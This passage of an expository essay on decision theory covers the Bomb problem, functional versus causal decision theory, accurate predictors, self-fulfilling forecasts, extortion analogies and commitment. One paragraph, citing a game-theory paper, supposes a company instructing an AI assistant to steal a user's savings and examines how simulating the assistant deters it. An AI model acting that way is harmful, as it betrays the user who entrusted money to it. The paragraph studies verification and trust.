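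MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, discuss the same difficulty in the transparent-box problem. Someone who takes one box if and only if the million is missing falsifies any forecast of how many boxes he will take. They describe two repairs. Christopher Meacham barred such policies. Drescher, and later Yudkowsky and Soares, had the predictor forecast only what the person would do if he saw a full box.

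MacDermott and colleagues favour the second repair and generalise it, so that an accurate forecast depends on your policy and not directly on your act. If the forecast depends on your act, and you see the forecast before acting, each depends on the other. Your policy is in place before you see anything, so the predictor can consult it without circularity. They add that avoiding causal language would not help, because even the statistical claim that her forecasts match 99 percent of people's choices is false if those people are contrarians.

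In Bomb, this repair means that the predictor plants the bomb if and only if you would take Right after reading the bomb note. She can be right about all four policies. The contrarian would take Left if warned, so she leaves Left empty and tells him so. He then takes Right, but this doesn't falsify her forecast, because she predicted only how he would respond to a warning he never received. People who would take the predicted box all get the bomb note and pay $100. This rule gives them an *r* of 1, as the usual defence of Left requires.

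### Forecasts that stay true once published

Social scientists worried about self-defeating forecasts long before Newcomb's problem. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people can react to them in ways that make them false. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon about election polls both answered this worry in 1954.

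Both papers used the idea of a *fixed point*, a value that a function returns unchanged. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the result once people have reacted to it. A public forecast P* comes true if

R(P*) = P*

Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some voters favour whoever seems to be behind, so if a pollster publishes a forecast P, the candidate gets R(P) = 0.8 − 0.4P. If the pollster publishes 60 percent, the candidate gets 56 percent. If the pollster publishes 57.1 percent (0.8/1.4), the forecast will be right, because that figure already includes the voters' reaction to it.

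Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains the conditions under which such a forecast must exist. The quantities have to stay within bounds, and R has to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The proofs rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is easy to see for a single percentage. When the forecast is 0, the result can't be below it, and when the forecast is 100, the result can't be above it. If the result never jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the two must be equal somewhere.

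The four policies in Bomb lack this continuity. With 0 for Left and 1 for Right, the two constant policies each have one fixed point, the policy of taking the predicted box has two, and the contrarian policy has none because R(0) = 1 and R(1) = 0. If the predictor could instead write "I give Right a probability of P", a contrarian who then took Right with probability 1 − P would have a fixed point at P = ½, and a note giving that probability would be accurate.

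It is often easier to announce a true prediction about a large group than about a single contrarian. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits, and savers in a bank run are trackers. If drivers differ in how much traffic they will tolerate, their combined response changes gradually as the traffic forecast changes, so some forecast can come true even though each driver would react against it.

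Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can be possible even if a correct private one is not. The same is true of readers who take whichever box the note predicts. A predictor who does not know what these readers would do without a note can still correctly announce what they will do after reading one.

Grunberg and Modigliani proved only that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera notes that to find it, the forecaster must know R, including how much people will believe her. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* disputes Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

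Perdomo avoids the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise. He requires forecasts to match results on average, both overall and under a chosen collection of further checks. He proves that a forecaster can learn to meet this standard efficiently by publishing forecasts and observing the results, however abruptly people react. For example, a contrarian might choose Right whenever the stated probability of Right is below 50 percent and Left otherwise. If the predictor writes "49.9 percent" half the time and "50.1 percent" the other half, the contrarian takes Right half the time, and the average forecast is correct. But the contrarian takes Right every time the note reads "49.9 percent". Perdomo's result doesn't give the contrarian a truthful note in the sense used here, because the forecast is right only on average.

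Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can match results on average yet explain none of the variation in them, in cases where a different forecast would have steered people towards more predictable behaviour. In Bomb too, an accurate forecast may not be the best one available. "Right, bomb in Left" and "Left, no bomb" are equally accurate for someone who takes the predicted box, but the first costs the reader $100 more.

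### Adding the possibility of no note

Another commenter under Heighn's post allowed the predictor to leave no note. You can then face three situations, with two choices in each, so there are eight policies. The commenter thought MacAskill was wrong to compare only "take Left" with "take Right", as if adding a note changed nothing.

The commenter supposed that the predictor leaves a note with a fixed probability pN, whatever she forecast, and that the note honestly reports her forecast with a fixed probability pT. Now consider someone who takes Left when there is no note and takes the other box when there is one. Every honest note makes the forecast wrong, which happens with probability pN × pT. (If she lies to him, her forecast comes true. She expects Left, writes "Right", and he takes Left.) Since her error rate is below 10⁻²⁴,

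pN × pT < 10⁻²⁴

On these assumptions, she can't routinely leave honest notes. If her notes are nearly always honest, she must hardly ever leave one.

The commenter concluded that FDT recommends taking Left if there is no note and Right if you read that Left contains a bomb. If the note reads "Left, no bomb", you should take Left only if you trust the note enough. If you value your life at $10 million, the note must be at least 99.999 percent likely to be true, because a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying is as bad as paying $100.

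This advice makes sense if you know only the predictor's overall error rate. That rate could be low even if she were wrong every time she left a note, so you can't infer from it how well she predicts reactions to notes. But if you also know that she is just as accurate when she leaves a note, a policy of taking Left when warned can again be cheaper when judged in advance.

The bound assumes that the chance of a note is the same for every reader and that the error rate of 10⁻²⁴ holds for every possible policy, even one that nobody has. The commenter acknowledged having assumed fixed probabilities and said that a fuller analysis would let them vary. If the error rate describes only the people the predictor meets, and none of them is a contrarian, she can leave everyone an honest note.

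The bound does not apply to a predictor who can choose when to leave a note, even if she meets contrarians. The table shows what she can do without being wrong. If she leaves no note, she still predicts your choice and plants a bomb if she expects you to choose Right.

| Choice with no note | Response to notes | What she can do without being wrong | Your cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | always Left | no note, or "Left, no bomb" | $0 |
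| Left | always Right | no note, or "Right, bomb in Left" | $0 or $100 |
| Left | the predicted box | no note, or either note | $0 or $100 |
| Left | the other box | no note | $0 |
| Right | always Left | no note, or "Left, no bomb" | $100 or $0 |
| Right | always Right | no note, or "Right, bomb in Left" | $100 |
| Right | the predicted box | no note, or either note | $0 or $100 |
| Right | the other box | no note | $100 |

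Every row contains at least one option, so the predictor can be right about anyone. She could leave the bomb note for everyone who would take Right on reading it, and no note for anyone else. Bomb notes would then be as common as such readers, and all of the notes would be true.

If the predictor wants people to pay, only those who take Left both without a note and when warned are safe from her. The argument for Left then applies again, and so does the remote chance of burning to death. FDT's advice in Bomb therefore depends on how she decides whom to write to, which MacAskill's description does not specify.

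### Straight and counterfactual predictors

Stuart Armstrong's 2026 post on predictors reaches a related conclusion from the order in which the predictor must act. In his terms, a *straight predictor* forecasts what will happen and does not visibly change the situation in response. The predictor in Newcomb's original problem is straight because she fills the box out of sight. A *counterfactual predictor*, like the one in the transparent-box problem, forecasts what you would do in a situation that may never arise.

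Armstrong argues that a straight predictor can't leave an informative note in Bomb. To predict how you will behave with the note in front of you, she has to write it before she runs the simulation, and she decides whether to plant the bomb only after seeing the result. The wording is therefore the same whether or not she plants the bomb.

Suppose the predictor gives everyone a note saying that she predicted Right and put a bomb in Left. She simulates each person reading it, and puts a bomb in Left only if the simulated person takes Right. People who take Left therefore read the same warning and find an empty box. If you know she works this way, you should ignore the note, since everyone gets the same one. You are then in the closed-box version of Bomb, in which EDT recommends Left and both choices are ratifiable under CDT.

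To make the note informative, the predictor could simulate you reading the warning, then leave both the warning and the bomb if you take Right in the simulation, and neither if you take Left. If you would take Left, the situation she simulated never arises, so she is a counterfactual predictor. Armstrong likens her to someone who demands a ransom only from people who would pay. She is also counterfactual if she forecasts your choice without a note and then leaves one, or if she compares your reactions to several notes before choosing among them.

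His argument assumes that her forecast determines whether she plants the bomb. If she tosses a coin instead, like the unskilled predictor in the repeated version of Bomb, she can leave a note revealing exactly what is in the box. So an informative note requires a counterfactual predictor only when whoever leaves it bases the decision to plant the bomb on your reaction.

### Whether you might be the simulation

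MacAskill's objection to FDT is that you would take Left "in the full knowledge" that you will burn to death. Heighn denies that you have this knowledge, because the predictor simulated you and the simulation had the same evidence, so you can't tell which of the two you are. If you are the simulation and take Left, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the real you takes it unharmed and saves $100.

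Heighn illustrates the mistake with a case called Identical Rooms. You wake in one of two identical rooms, depending on a fair coin toss, and may take a box. It contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so taking it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what you should do if the coin landed tails is pointless, because you can't know that it did. Heighn thinks MacAskill asks a similarly pointless question about someone who knows the bomb is real.

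The reply requires the simulated you to have read the bomb note. Otherwise, reading it would show that you are real. The reply also requires you to care about the real person's money even if you are the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself, the person now reading the note, should take Right, because it saves her life if she is real and her choice doesn't matter to her if she is the simulation.

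Suppose both conditions hold, and let p be your credence that you are the real reader of a bomb note. If you are real, taking Left costs you L and taking Right costs $100. If you are the simulation, taking Left saves the real person $100, provided that she takes Left when it is empty. Under CDT, the advantage of Left over Right is

(1 − p) × $100 + p × ($100 − L) = $100 − pL

With L at $10 million, Left is better if p is below 1 in 100,000. An even chance of being the simulation is therefore far too low to make CDT favour Left, although it was enough to make CDT favour one box in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem.

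Your credence p also depends on what you expect to do. If you are confident that you take Right when warned, the real you reads a bomb note too, so p should be about one half, and Right is better. If you are confident that you take Left, the real you reads a bomb note only when the predictor makes a mistake, so you are almost certainly the simulation, and Left is better. Both choices are therefore ratifiable, as they were when the boxes were closed. EDT recommends Left, because supposing that you take Left lowers your credence that you are real. Uncertainty about who you are thus partly undoes the effect of reading the note, since it gives followers of EDT a reason to take Left but gives causal choosers one only if they already expect to take Left.

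A commenter tested Heighn's reply with a predictor who deduces what you would do by carefully analysing your brain, rather than by running a simulation. FDT still recommends Left, because your policy still determines whether she plants the bomb. But you now have no particular reason to think you might be simulated, so you do seem to know that Left will kill you. The commenter thought you would obviously do better to take Right unless you were almost certain the predictor had secretly run a faithful simulation.

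Heighn could answer, as Neal argued about Newcomb's problem, that near-perfect accuracy requires a detailed simulation. This may well be true for a human brain and an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, but it is much less plausible for a simple computer program, whose output a predictor might prove from its code without running it. FDT recommends the same choice to the program whether or not the predictor runs it. Other commenters agreed that you can apply FDT without wondering whether you are simulated. Heighn's reply therefore works best for Bomb as MacAskill wrote it, with a simulation that reads the note. It doesn't explain why FDT would be right to recommend Left when the predictor uses another method.

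### Notes caused by the act itself

All these predictors work from facts about you that are already in place when they write. Gallow considers informants who get their information from the future itself. He defines *foreknowledge* as knowledge that is at least partly about future events, when those events cause your belief. His "oracle" might be a time traveller, or have eyes that detect particles arriving from the future. You trust her reports about the future as you would trust an ordinary witness's reports about the past.

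In his case Sticker, Santa has left two gifts under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains this year's hottest toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either gift, which has no effect on who opens which gift. The oracle tells you that the gift you put the sticker on will be the one with the toy. You want the toy and don't care about the sticker. Which gift should you put the sticker on?

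Before she spoke, there were four possibilities, since the toy and the sticker could each have gone to you or to your sister. Now either you have both or your sister does. Under EDT, you should put the sticker on your own gift, because then you certainly have the toy. Under CDT, it doesn't matter where you put the sticker, because moving it would not move the toy. Let c be your credence that you will put the sticker on your own gift, which is now also your credence that the toy is yours. If having the toy is worth 1, either placement has an expected value of c.

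Christopher Hitchcock proposes a rule that agrees with CDT in ordinary cases but not here. A causal chooser accounts for the oracle's news and then supposes that she performs the act. Hitchcock reverses the order. You first suppose that you put the sticker on your gift, which leaves the toy equally likely to be in either gift. You then add the news that the gift with the sticker holds the toy, and conclude that the toy is yours. Putting the sticker on your own gift is therefore worth 1, and putting it on your sister's is worth 0.

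As in No Difference, Gallow sides with CDT because you control how confident you should be that you have the toy, but not whether you have it.

To work out what would have happened if you had put the sticker on the other gift, Gallow keeps the toy where Santa put it and supposes that you place the sticker without being influenced by anything earlier. The gift with the sticker might then contain coal. An opponent might object that the oracle would still have made her announcement and, since she tells the truth, Santa would have put the toy in that other gift. Gallow agrees that this reasoning is tempting, because we usually hold the past fixed when we imagine acting differently. But here your act is one of the causes of her announcement, so it is part of your own causal past, and you can't hold all of that past fixed while supposing that you act differently.

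His reply is as strong for Sticker as for No Difference, because the two cases differ only in how the informant gets her information. Evidentialists can answer it the same way, since everyone who puts the sticker on their own gift finds the toy.

An oracle's news can also leave a causal chooser with two stable choices. In the Pauper's Problem, you will go into battle tomorrow and can spend your life savings on armour. Your chance of surviving is 90 percent with armour and 10 percent without. The oracle tells you that you will survive. Count survival as worth 10 and your savings as worth 1, and let c now be your credence that you will buy the armour. Gallow's version of CDT gives:

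U(buy) = 9 + c

U(don't buy) = 11 − 9c

Buying is better than keeping your money if c is above 1/5, and worse if it is below. Under EDT you should keep your money, because you survive either way and would rather have your savings.

Gallow thinks it is a mistake to reason that you will survive whatever you do. The oracle told you only that you will survive the choice you actually make. If you buy the armour and survive, it very probably saved your life, since you would have had a 90 percent chance of dying without it. If you don't buy it and survive, buying it would have been a waste of money. Either way, you are right to prefer your choice to the other, and what the oracle told you is true. Gallow still considers it a defect of CDT that its advice depends on what you expect to do, but he denies that foreknowledge creates the defect.

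The oracle might also announce your choice. Suppose you can take $1 or $100, and she tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow advises taking the $100, because the announcement doesn't change what either choice would get you. As you reach for the $100, you should become more confident that the oracle was wrong or that you misremember what she said. She can truthfully make this announcement only to someone who would ignore Gallow's advice, just as a predictor can truthfully write "Right, bomb in Left" only to someone who would take Right after reading it.

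Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that makes the opposite mistake without any oracle. It can take $5 or $10, and it searches for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it better off. One statement it considers is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the program proved this, it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because the program would not take the $10, and in logic a conditional counts as true when its "if" clause is false. Since a proof would make the statement true, Löb's theorem implies that a proof exists. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5 instead of the $10. Gallow's chooser avoids this mistake because, once she seriously considers the $100, she stops assuming that she will choose the $1.

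## One person's decision or a game against the predictor (2019–2026)

Some defenders of FDT compare the predictor in Bomb to a blackmailer. Refusing a blackmailer can be sensible even by CDT's standard, because she or someone else may learn that threatening you doesn't work. MacAskill designed Bomb so that nobody could learn anything from your taking Left.

### The last person in the universe

In Bomb, the predictor is long dead when you find her note, and you are the last person in the universe. If MacAskill had left these details out, CDT might have recommended Left because of its later effects, and then the case would not have separated CDT from FDT.

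| Possible reason to take Left | What it requires | In Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Someone who hears what you did | You never meet anyone again |
| Deterrence | Someone who might otherwise plant more bombs | The predictor is dead and you are alone |
| Future gain | Another prediction about you | Nobody will predict you again |
| The earlier forecast | A predictor who foresaw how you would respond to the note | Still present |

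Only the forecast remains, and it matters to FDT but not to CDT. Schwarz isolated the choice in his $1 blackmail case in much the same way, by making a refusal useless as a signal to future blackmailers. But his blackmailer is alive and wants the dollar, whereas nobody in Bomb wants anything from you. (Taken literally, the last person in the universe has no use for $100 either. The glitter in Bomb* avoids this problem, since cleaning up is a nuisance even if you live alone.)

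One of MacAskill's readers compared taking Left to retaliating after a nuclear attack. A country that always does what is best in its present situation would not strike back, because deterrence would already have failed and retaliating would bring no later benefit. An enemy who knew this would have less reason to hold back in the first place. The comparison depends on the enemy caring how the country would respond.

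### The predictor as a second player

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a Stackelberg game, which the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934, a *leader* commits to a move. A *follower* sees the move and responds as best suits her, so the leader can choose with the follower's response in mind.

Nicolas Macé, a contributor to LessWrong, suggests reading problems with a perfect predictor as games of this kind. You are the leader and the predictor is the follower. She acts before you do, but she is the follower because she knows your move when she makes hers. In Newcomb's problem, leading with one-boxing gets you $1 million and leading with two-boxing gets you $1,000. In Bomb, you lead with a policy for responding to the note, and if that policy is to take Left, she puts no bomb in it.

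A causal theorist can object that a leader must be able to affect what the follower sees. By the time you stand in front of the boxes, the predictor has already moved, so you are the follower. The Stackelberg reading supports Left only if you are still choosing your policy, or if it is rational to choose as though you were.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study predictors who are players with their own interests. In their main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI assistant manage her savings of $100,000. If the company has told the assistant to cooperate, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If it has told the assistant to steal, Alice loses her savings and the company gains $150,000. Alice expects theft, so she leaves her money in the bank.

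Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and find out what it will do, and the company can't tell whether she has. Let d be the probability that the company plans to steal:

U(trust blindly) = $25,000 × (1 − d) − $100,000 × d

U(simulate first) = $25,000 × (1 − d) − $7,000

These are equal when d is 0.07. The company can steal only if Alice trusts it blindly. If she does so one time in six, planning to steal earns the company an average of $150,000/6 = $25,000, the same as cooperating. So there is an equilibrium in which the company plans to steal 7 percent of the time and Alice simulates five times in six. Neither could do better by changing strategy alone. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

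If someone paid Alice to simulate, she would always do it. The company would then be a Stackelberg leader, and it would cooperate because she would be sure to catch it if it didn't. The predictor in Newcomb's problem resembles this Alice. Kovařík and colleagues point out that philosophers writing about the problem generally give the predictor a fixed rule rather than a strategy. The predictor never considers skipping a prediction to save its cost, so you can't gamble that she will. The Stackelberg reading therefore gets the payoffs right but leaves out much of what makes a game between two strategic players hard.

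Someone who can predict may also do worse than someone who can't. In another of their games, the simulator gets 2 and her opponent gets 1 when she can't simulate him. If someone pays her to simulate him, he can choose a different move, knowing that she will see it and adapt. He then gets 2 and she gets 1. An extortionist who can foresee refusals is in a similar position.

### Bomb as a ransom demand

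Armstrong argued in 2026 that a counterfactual predictor turns a decision problem into a game. He compares the predictor to the proposer in the ultimatum game, who offers another person a share of some money. If that person rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People tend to reject very unequal offers, so proposers learn to make fairer ones. The proposer's offer depends on how the other person would have responded to an offer she never makes.

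Armstrong then turns Bomb into a ransomware attack, in which an extortionist encrypts a company's data and demands money to restore it:

1. The extortionist predicts how the company would respond to a ransom note, just as the predictor simulates you.
2. If she expects the company to pay, she encrypts its data and leaves the note. This corresponds to planting the bomb.
3. If she expects the company to refuse, she leaves it alone, so there is no bomb.
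4. A company that finds the note can pay $100 and recover its data, which corresponds to taking Right. Or it can refuse and lose the data, which corresponds to taking Left when there is a bomb in it.

Suppose the data are worth $10,000 to the company and a failed attack costs the extortionist $20.

| | She attacks | She doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| The company would pay | Company loses $100, she gains $100 | Nothing changes |
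| The company would refuse | Company loses $10,000, she loses $20 | Nothing changes |

If the extortionist can't foresee the company's response, she can still reason that a company under attack would rather lose $100 than $10,000, so she attacks and the company pays. If she can foresee it, and the company has a firm policy of refusing, she expects to lose $20 and doesn't attack. A company that refuses then loses money only when she predicts wrongly. With these figures, refusing is the cheaper policy as long as fewer than about one in a hundred of her predictions are wrong.

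A predictor as accurate as the one in Bomb almost never makes a mistake. When it does, the company finds a note and loses its data, just as an FDT chooser finds a real bomb and takes Left anyway. Armstrong accepts this loss because the policy does well in almost every other case.

He says his only addition to Bomb is that the extortionist loses if the company refuses, since she has wasted her effort and may attract the police or bad publicity. He added this loss to give her a reason to leave refusers alone. But he also gave her a reason to attack, because she collects the ransom. MacAskill doesn't say who receives the $100 in Bomb, but it is almost certainly not the predictor, who is dead.

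### A predictor who wants nothing

Suppose the predictor has no interests and simply follows the rule of planting a bomb if and only if you would take Right after reading the note. She then behaves exactly like an extortionist who most wants to plant a bomb and see you pay, but would rather plant no bomb than see you burn. The comparison with extortion holds to the extent that each of your policies has the same outcome for you whether she is greedy or indifferent.

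Armstrong claims more generally that you can always redescribe a counterfactual predictor as a player pursuing her own good. Macé had earlier proposed a similar reading, but conceded when a reader questioned it that a predictor's behaviour might not fit any utility function. Counterfactual mugging shows the difficulty. In this problem, the predictor gives you $10,000 after heads only if you would have paid her $100 after tails. Once the coin has landed heads, she gains nothing from your willingness to pay. If she cares only about what actually happens, she should give the money to everyone or to no one, unless she is indifferent. Her rule is the best one for her only if she cares directly about what you would have done. Macé still thinks that game theory is useful when we can regard the predictor as an agent, even an imperfectly rational one.

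The comparison with extortion is also weaker when the predictor wants nothing. By refusing a real extortionist, you deny her the ransom and make her pay for the attack, and you might value both even if you can't deter anyone. In Bomb, taking Left harms no one but you. Part of the feeling that people should stand up to extortionists may therefore come from features that MacAskill removed. Taking Left is still the cheaper policy on average, but that was already clear without the extortionist.

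Game theorists also don't generally say that the company should refuse once it has been attacked. If the extortionist can't predict, the game has two equilibria, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In one, she attacks and the company pays, and in the other, she stays away because the company would refuse. Unless the company has really bound itself to refuse, game theorists usually discard the second equilibrium because it rests on a threat that the company would have no reason to carry out.

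Demski thinks we can describe the dispute without a second player. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he treats Bomb as a game with one player, whose strategy assigns an act to each thing she might see. FDT recommends the strategy with the best average result. CDT's choice follows from also requiring the strategy to be best from each later point on. The two requirements agree in most games, but they conflict here because the predictor's act depends on the player's strategy.

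In the exchange about FDT that MIRI published, Soares's correspondent guessed that game theorists would get the right answer once someone had fully specified such problems. He suspected that people's mistake was in how they described accurate predictors, not in their decision theories. A full description settles which strategy has the best average result, but not whether to keep to that strategy after reading the note. Armstrong himself doubts that this can be settled by appealing to the word "rational". He sees it as an old dispute in game theory about whether to honour a commitment that no longer benefits you.

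### A pragmatic version of FDT

Armstrong's other proposal in 2026 was a "pragmatic" FDT, or p-FDT. A p-FDT chooser follows CDT unless she can find something in the world that matches her own decision process and can profit from the match. She takes four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and its expected utility.
2. She looks for processes that probably compute the same thing as her own, such as a predictor's simulation of her.
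3. For each one, she finds the policy that would be best if the other process followed it too. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If it isn't, she assumes that the world behaves as CDT supposes.
4. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats CDT's choice. Otherwise she follows CDT.

Let f be her decision process, g another process, and φ a reversible way of translating the inputs and outputs of f into those of g. The two match if

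g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

Translating the input and then running g gives the same result as running f and then translating the output. The match can be partial. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a low offer. She can look for a match using ordinary methods, such as trying many inputs to see whether any makes the two processes diverge.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose she would otherwise take both boxes and is 99 percent confident that the second is empty. Let q be her probability that the predictor perfectly simulated her. Then:

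Both boxes, by CDT = $11,000

One box, by p-FDT = q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $10,000

One-boxing is better if q is above about 0.00101. She can therefore be very doubtful about the simulation and still take one box.

This theory is strongest against MacAskill's objection that there may be no fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. Armstrong doesn't need such a fact, because he asks only whether someone can find a translation, check it and use it, as with the two calculators. Nobody has found a translation between a person's decisions and the US economy that she could profit from, so she can ignore the economy. Armstrong also doesn't have to describe a world in which mathematics is different, because he specifies which processes change with her policy and leaves the rest to ordinary causal reasoning.

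He accepts the sudden changes of advice that MacAskill found implausible. A p-FDT chooser takes both boxes if the predictor looks only at her nationality, because she can't change it by choosing differently. She takes one box if the predictor simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality. p-FDT's advice changes twice as predictor and chooser become more sophisticated, each time because the usable match has changed. This explains the changes, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks one-boxing is right whenever the predictor is accurate.

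MacAskill's objection about Bomb itself still applies to the theory. Suppose a p-FDT chooser sees the bomb and values her life at $10 million. Let q be her probability, now that she has seen it, that the predictor's simulation matched her response to the note. Taking Left is then worth −(1 − q) × $10 million and taking Right is worth −$100, so she takes Left only if she is more than 99.999 percent confident in the match. But if she intends to take Left, the bomb is strong evidence that there was no match. If she lowers q accordingly, she takes Right, as she would under CDT. If she keeps the probability she had before seeing the bomb, she may take Left and violate Guaranteed Payoffs. Armstrong's defence of losing in the rare bad case requires the earlier probability, but he doesn't explain in his four steps why she should use it.

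He also acknowledges that people who are better at finding matches will choose differently from people who are worse at it, and that a predictor could defeat the theory by rewarding the chooser for adopting her second-best policy.

### What a decision theory evaluates

MacAskill uses "evaluative focal point", a term from moral philosophy, for whatever a theory evaluates, such as acts, rules, motives or characters. A theory can evaluate one of these directly and another only indirectly. For example, a rule-consequentialist judges sets of rules by their consequences but judges an act by whether it conforms to the best rules, so the right act need not have the best consequences. MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly treat acts similarly, approving them because they come from the best decision procedure.

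Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory you would want your daughter to follow. MacAskill replies that the answer depends on the world she lives in and on what you know. If long-dead predictors had filled closed boxes and you didn't know what was inside, you might hope she followed EDT or FDT. If you could see inside and she couldn't, you would hope she followed CDT. Similarly, if you saw her reading the note in Bomb, you would want her to take Right, even if you had once hoped she would become someone who takes Left.

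Demski answers that we can also evaluate the output of a decision procedure for a particular input. MacAskill's own Global CDT applies CDT's standard to everything, not just to acts. It implies that the best output for someone who reads the bomb note is Left, because having this output causes an accurate predictor to leave that box empty. Demski also thinks that FDT is more stable, because followers of CDT and EDT would often choose FDT for their later decisions if they could, whereas followers of FDT would keep it. But a causal theorist can accept that it would be good to have Left as your output and still deny that you should choose Left, just as he already accepts that a disposition can be good to have and denies that you should act on it.

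### Binding yourself to Left

A causal theorist will even help bring about the disposition to take Left. Suppose you know about Bomb before the predictor simulates you, and you can bind yourself now to take Left whatever the note says. Under CDT, binding yourself is an act with good effects, because it causes the predictor to forecast Left. If L is again the dollar value of your life:

U(bind yourself to Left) = −10⁻²⁴ × L

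U(remain unbound) = −$100

The second figure is −$100 because an unbound causal chooser will take Right when warned, and the predictor will almost certainly foresee it. If you value your life at $10 million, you should be willing to pay almost $100 to bind yourself.

| Your situation | CDT's advice |
|---|---|
| Before the prediction, able to bind yourself | Bind yourself to Left |
| After reading the note, unbound | Take Right |
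| After reading the note, bound to Left | None, because you no longer have a choice |

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, explains why the last row matters. When he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers followed EDT. Many thought that committing to one box would make the million likely, and they agreed that the same reasoning applied to transparent boxes. Schwarz accepts that you should commit if you can do so before the prediction. But he thinks a person who has truly bound herself is like an automaton, carrying out her plan when the time comes without deciding anything. A rational person might therefore end up taking one box, although nobody could rationally *decide* to do so at that point.

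You might go further and bind yourself to do well in any such problem before you know which one you will face. Schwarz doubts that this would help in general, because you might instead meet a predictor like the one Bentham's Bulldog imagined, who rewards people for being two-boxers in the original problem. In Schwarz's version, Newcomb's Revenge, everyone takes both boxes, but people committed to one-boxing in the original leave with $1,000 and people committed to two-boxing leave with $1,001,000. A reader replied that rewards for trustworthiness are common and revengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered, much as he had in 2018, that real people also care about integrity. His doubt about binding yourself in general doesn't apply to binding yourself to Left when you already know you will face Bomb.

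In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*, Schmied considers the resolution to do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do, and describes it as loyalty to your past self. He compares it to deciding in the evening to get up early. When the alarm rings, you may get up because you decided to, even though you would rather sleep. He admits that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a resolution with a bomb in front of them, and he thinks that his framing ultimately fails.

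One of Schmied's readers wrote a different ending to his story, in which the man concludes that his commitment must have been weaker than he thought, and takes Right. This ending is more likely, even if the man had only a one-in-a-million chance of giving way before he saw the bomb. The predictor would almost certainly have planted a bomb if he was going to give way, but would have done so only once in 10²⁴ times if he was going to hold firm. Given the bomb, he is therefore about 10¹⁸ times more likely to give way than to hold firm. Another reader objected that Schmied was too quick to call the committed choice irrational, since we might still find an account of rationality on which a person never has to make herself irrational.

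Some philosophers have looked for such an account without any predictor. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou examines arguments that a rational person can stick to a plan even when her present preferences favour abandoning it. According to some of these arguments, she can rationally decline to reopen a settled question. According to others, we should evaluate her way of deliberating rather than each act, and if it serves her well, she can rationally follow it against her preferences. If an argument of this kind succeeds, Schwarz is wrong to think that a committed person must either decide afresh or act like an automaton. But these arguments apply only to someone who has already made a plan for Bomb.

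Two commenters on MacAskill's post discussed such a person, imagining that she cares only about herself, not about any simulated copy, and would have liked to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. They agreed that if she had not done so, she could rationally take Right. Followers of CDT and EDT say the same about anyone who is certain that she is real and that the bomb will kill her. Followers of FDT think she should take Left anyway, as though she had bound herself before the prediction. The remaining dispute is whether she has a reason to keep a commitment she would have wanted to make but never made.
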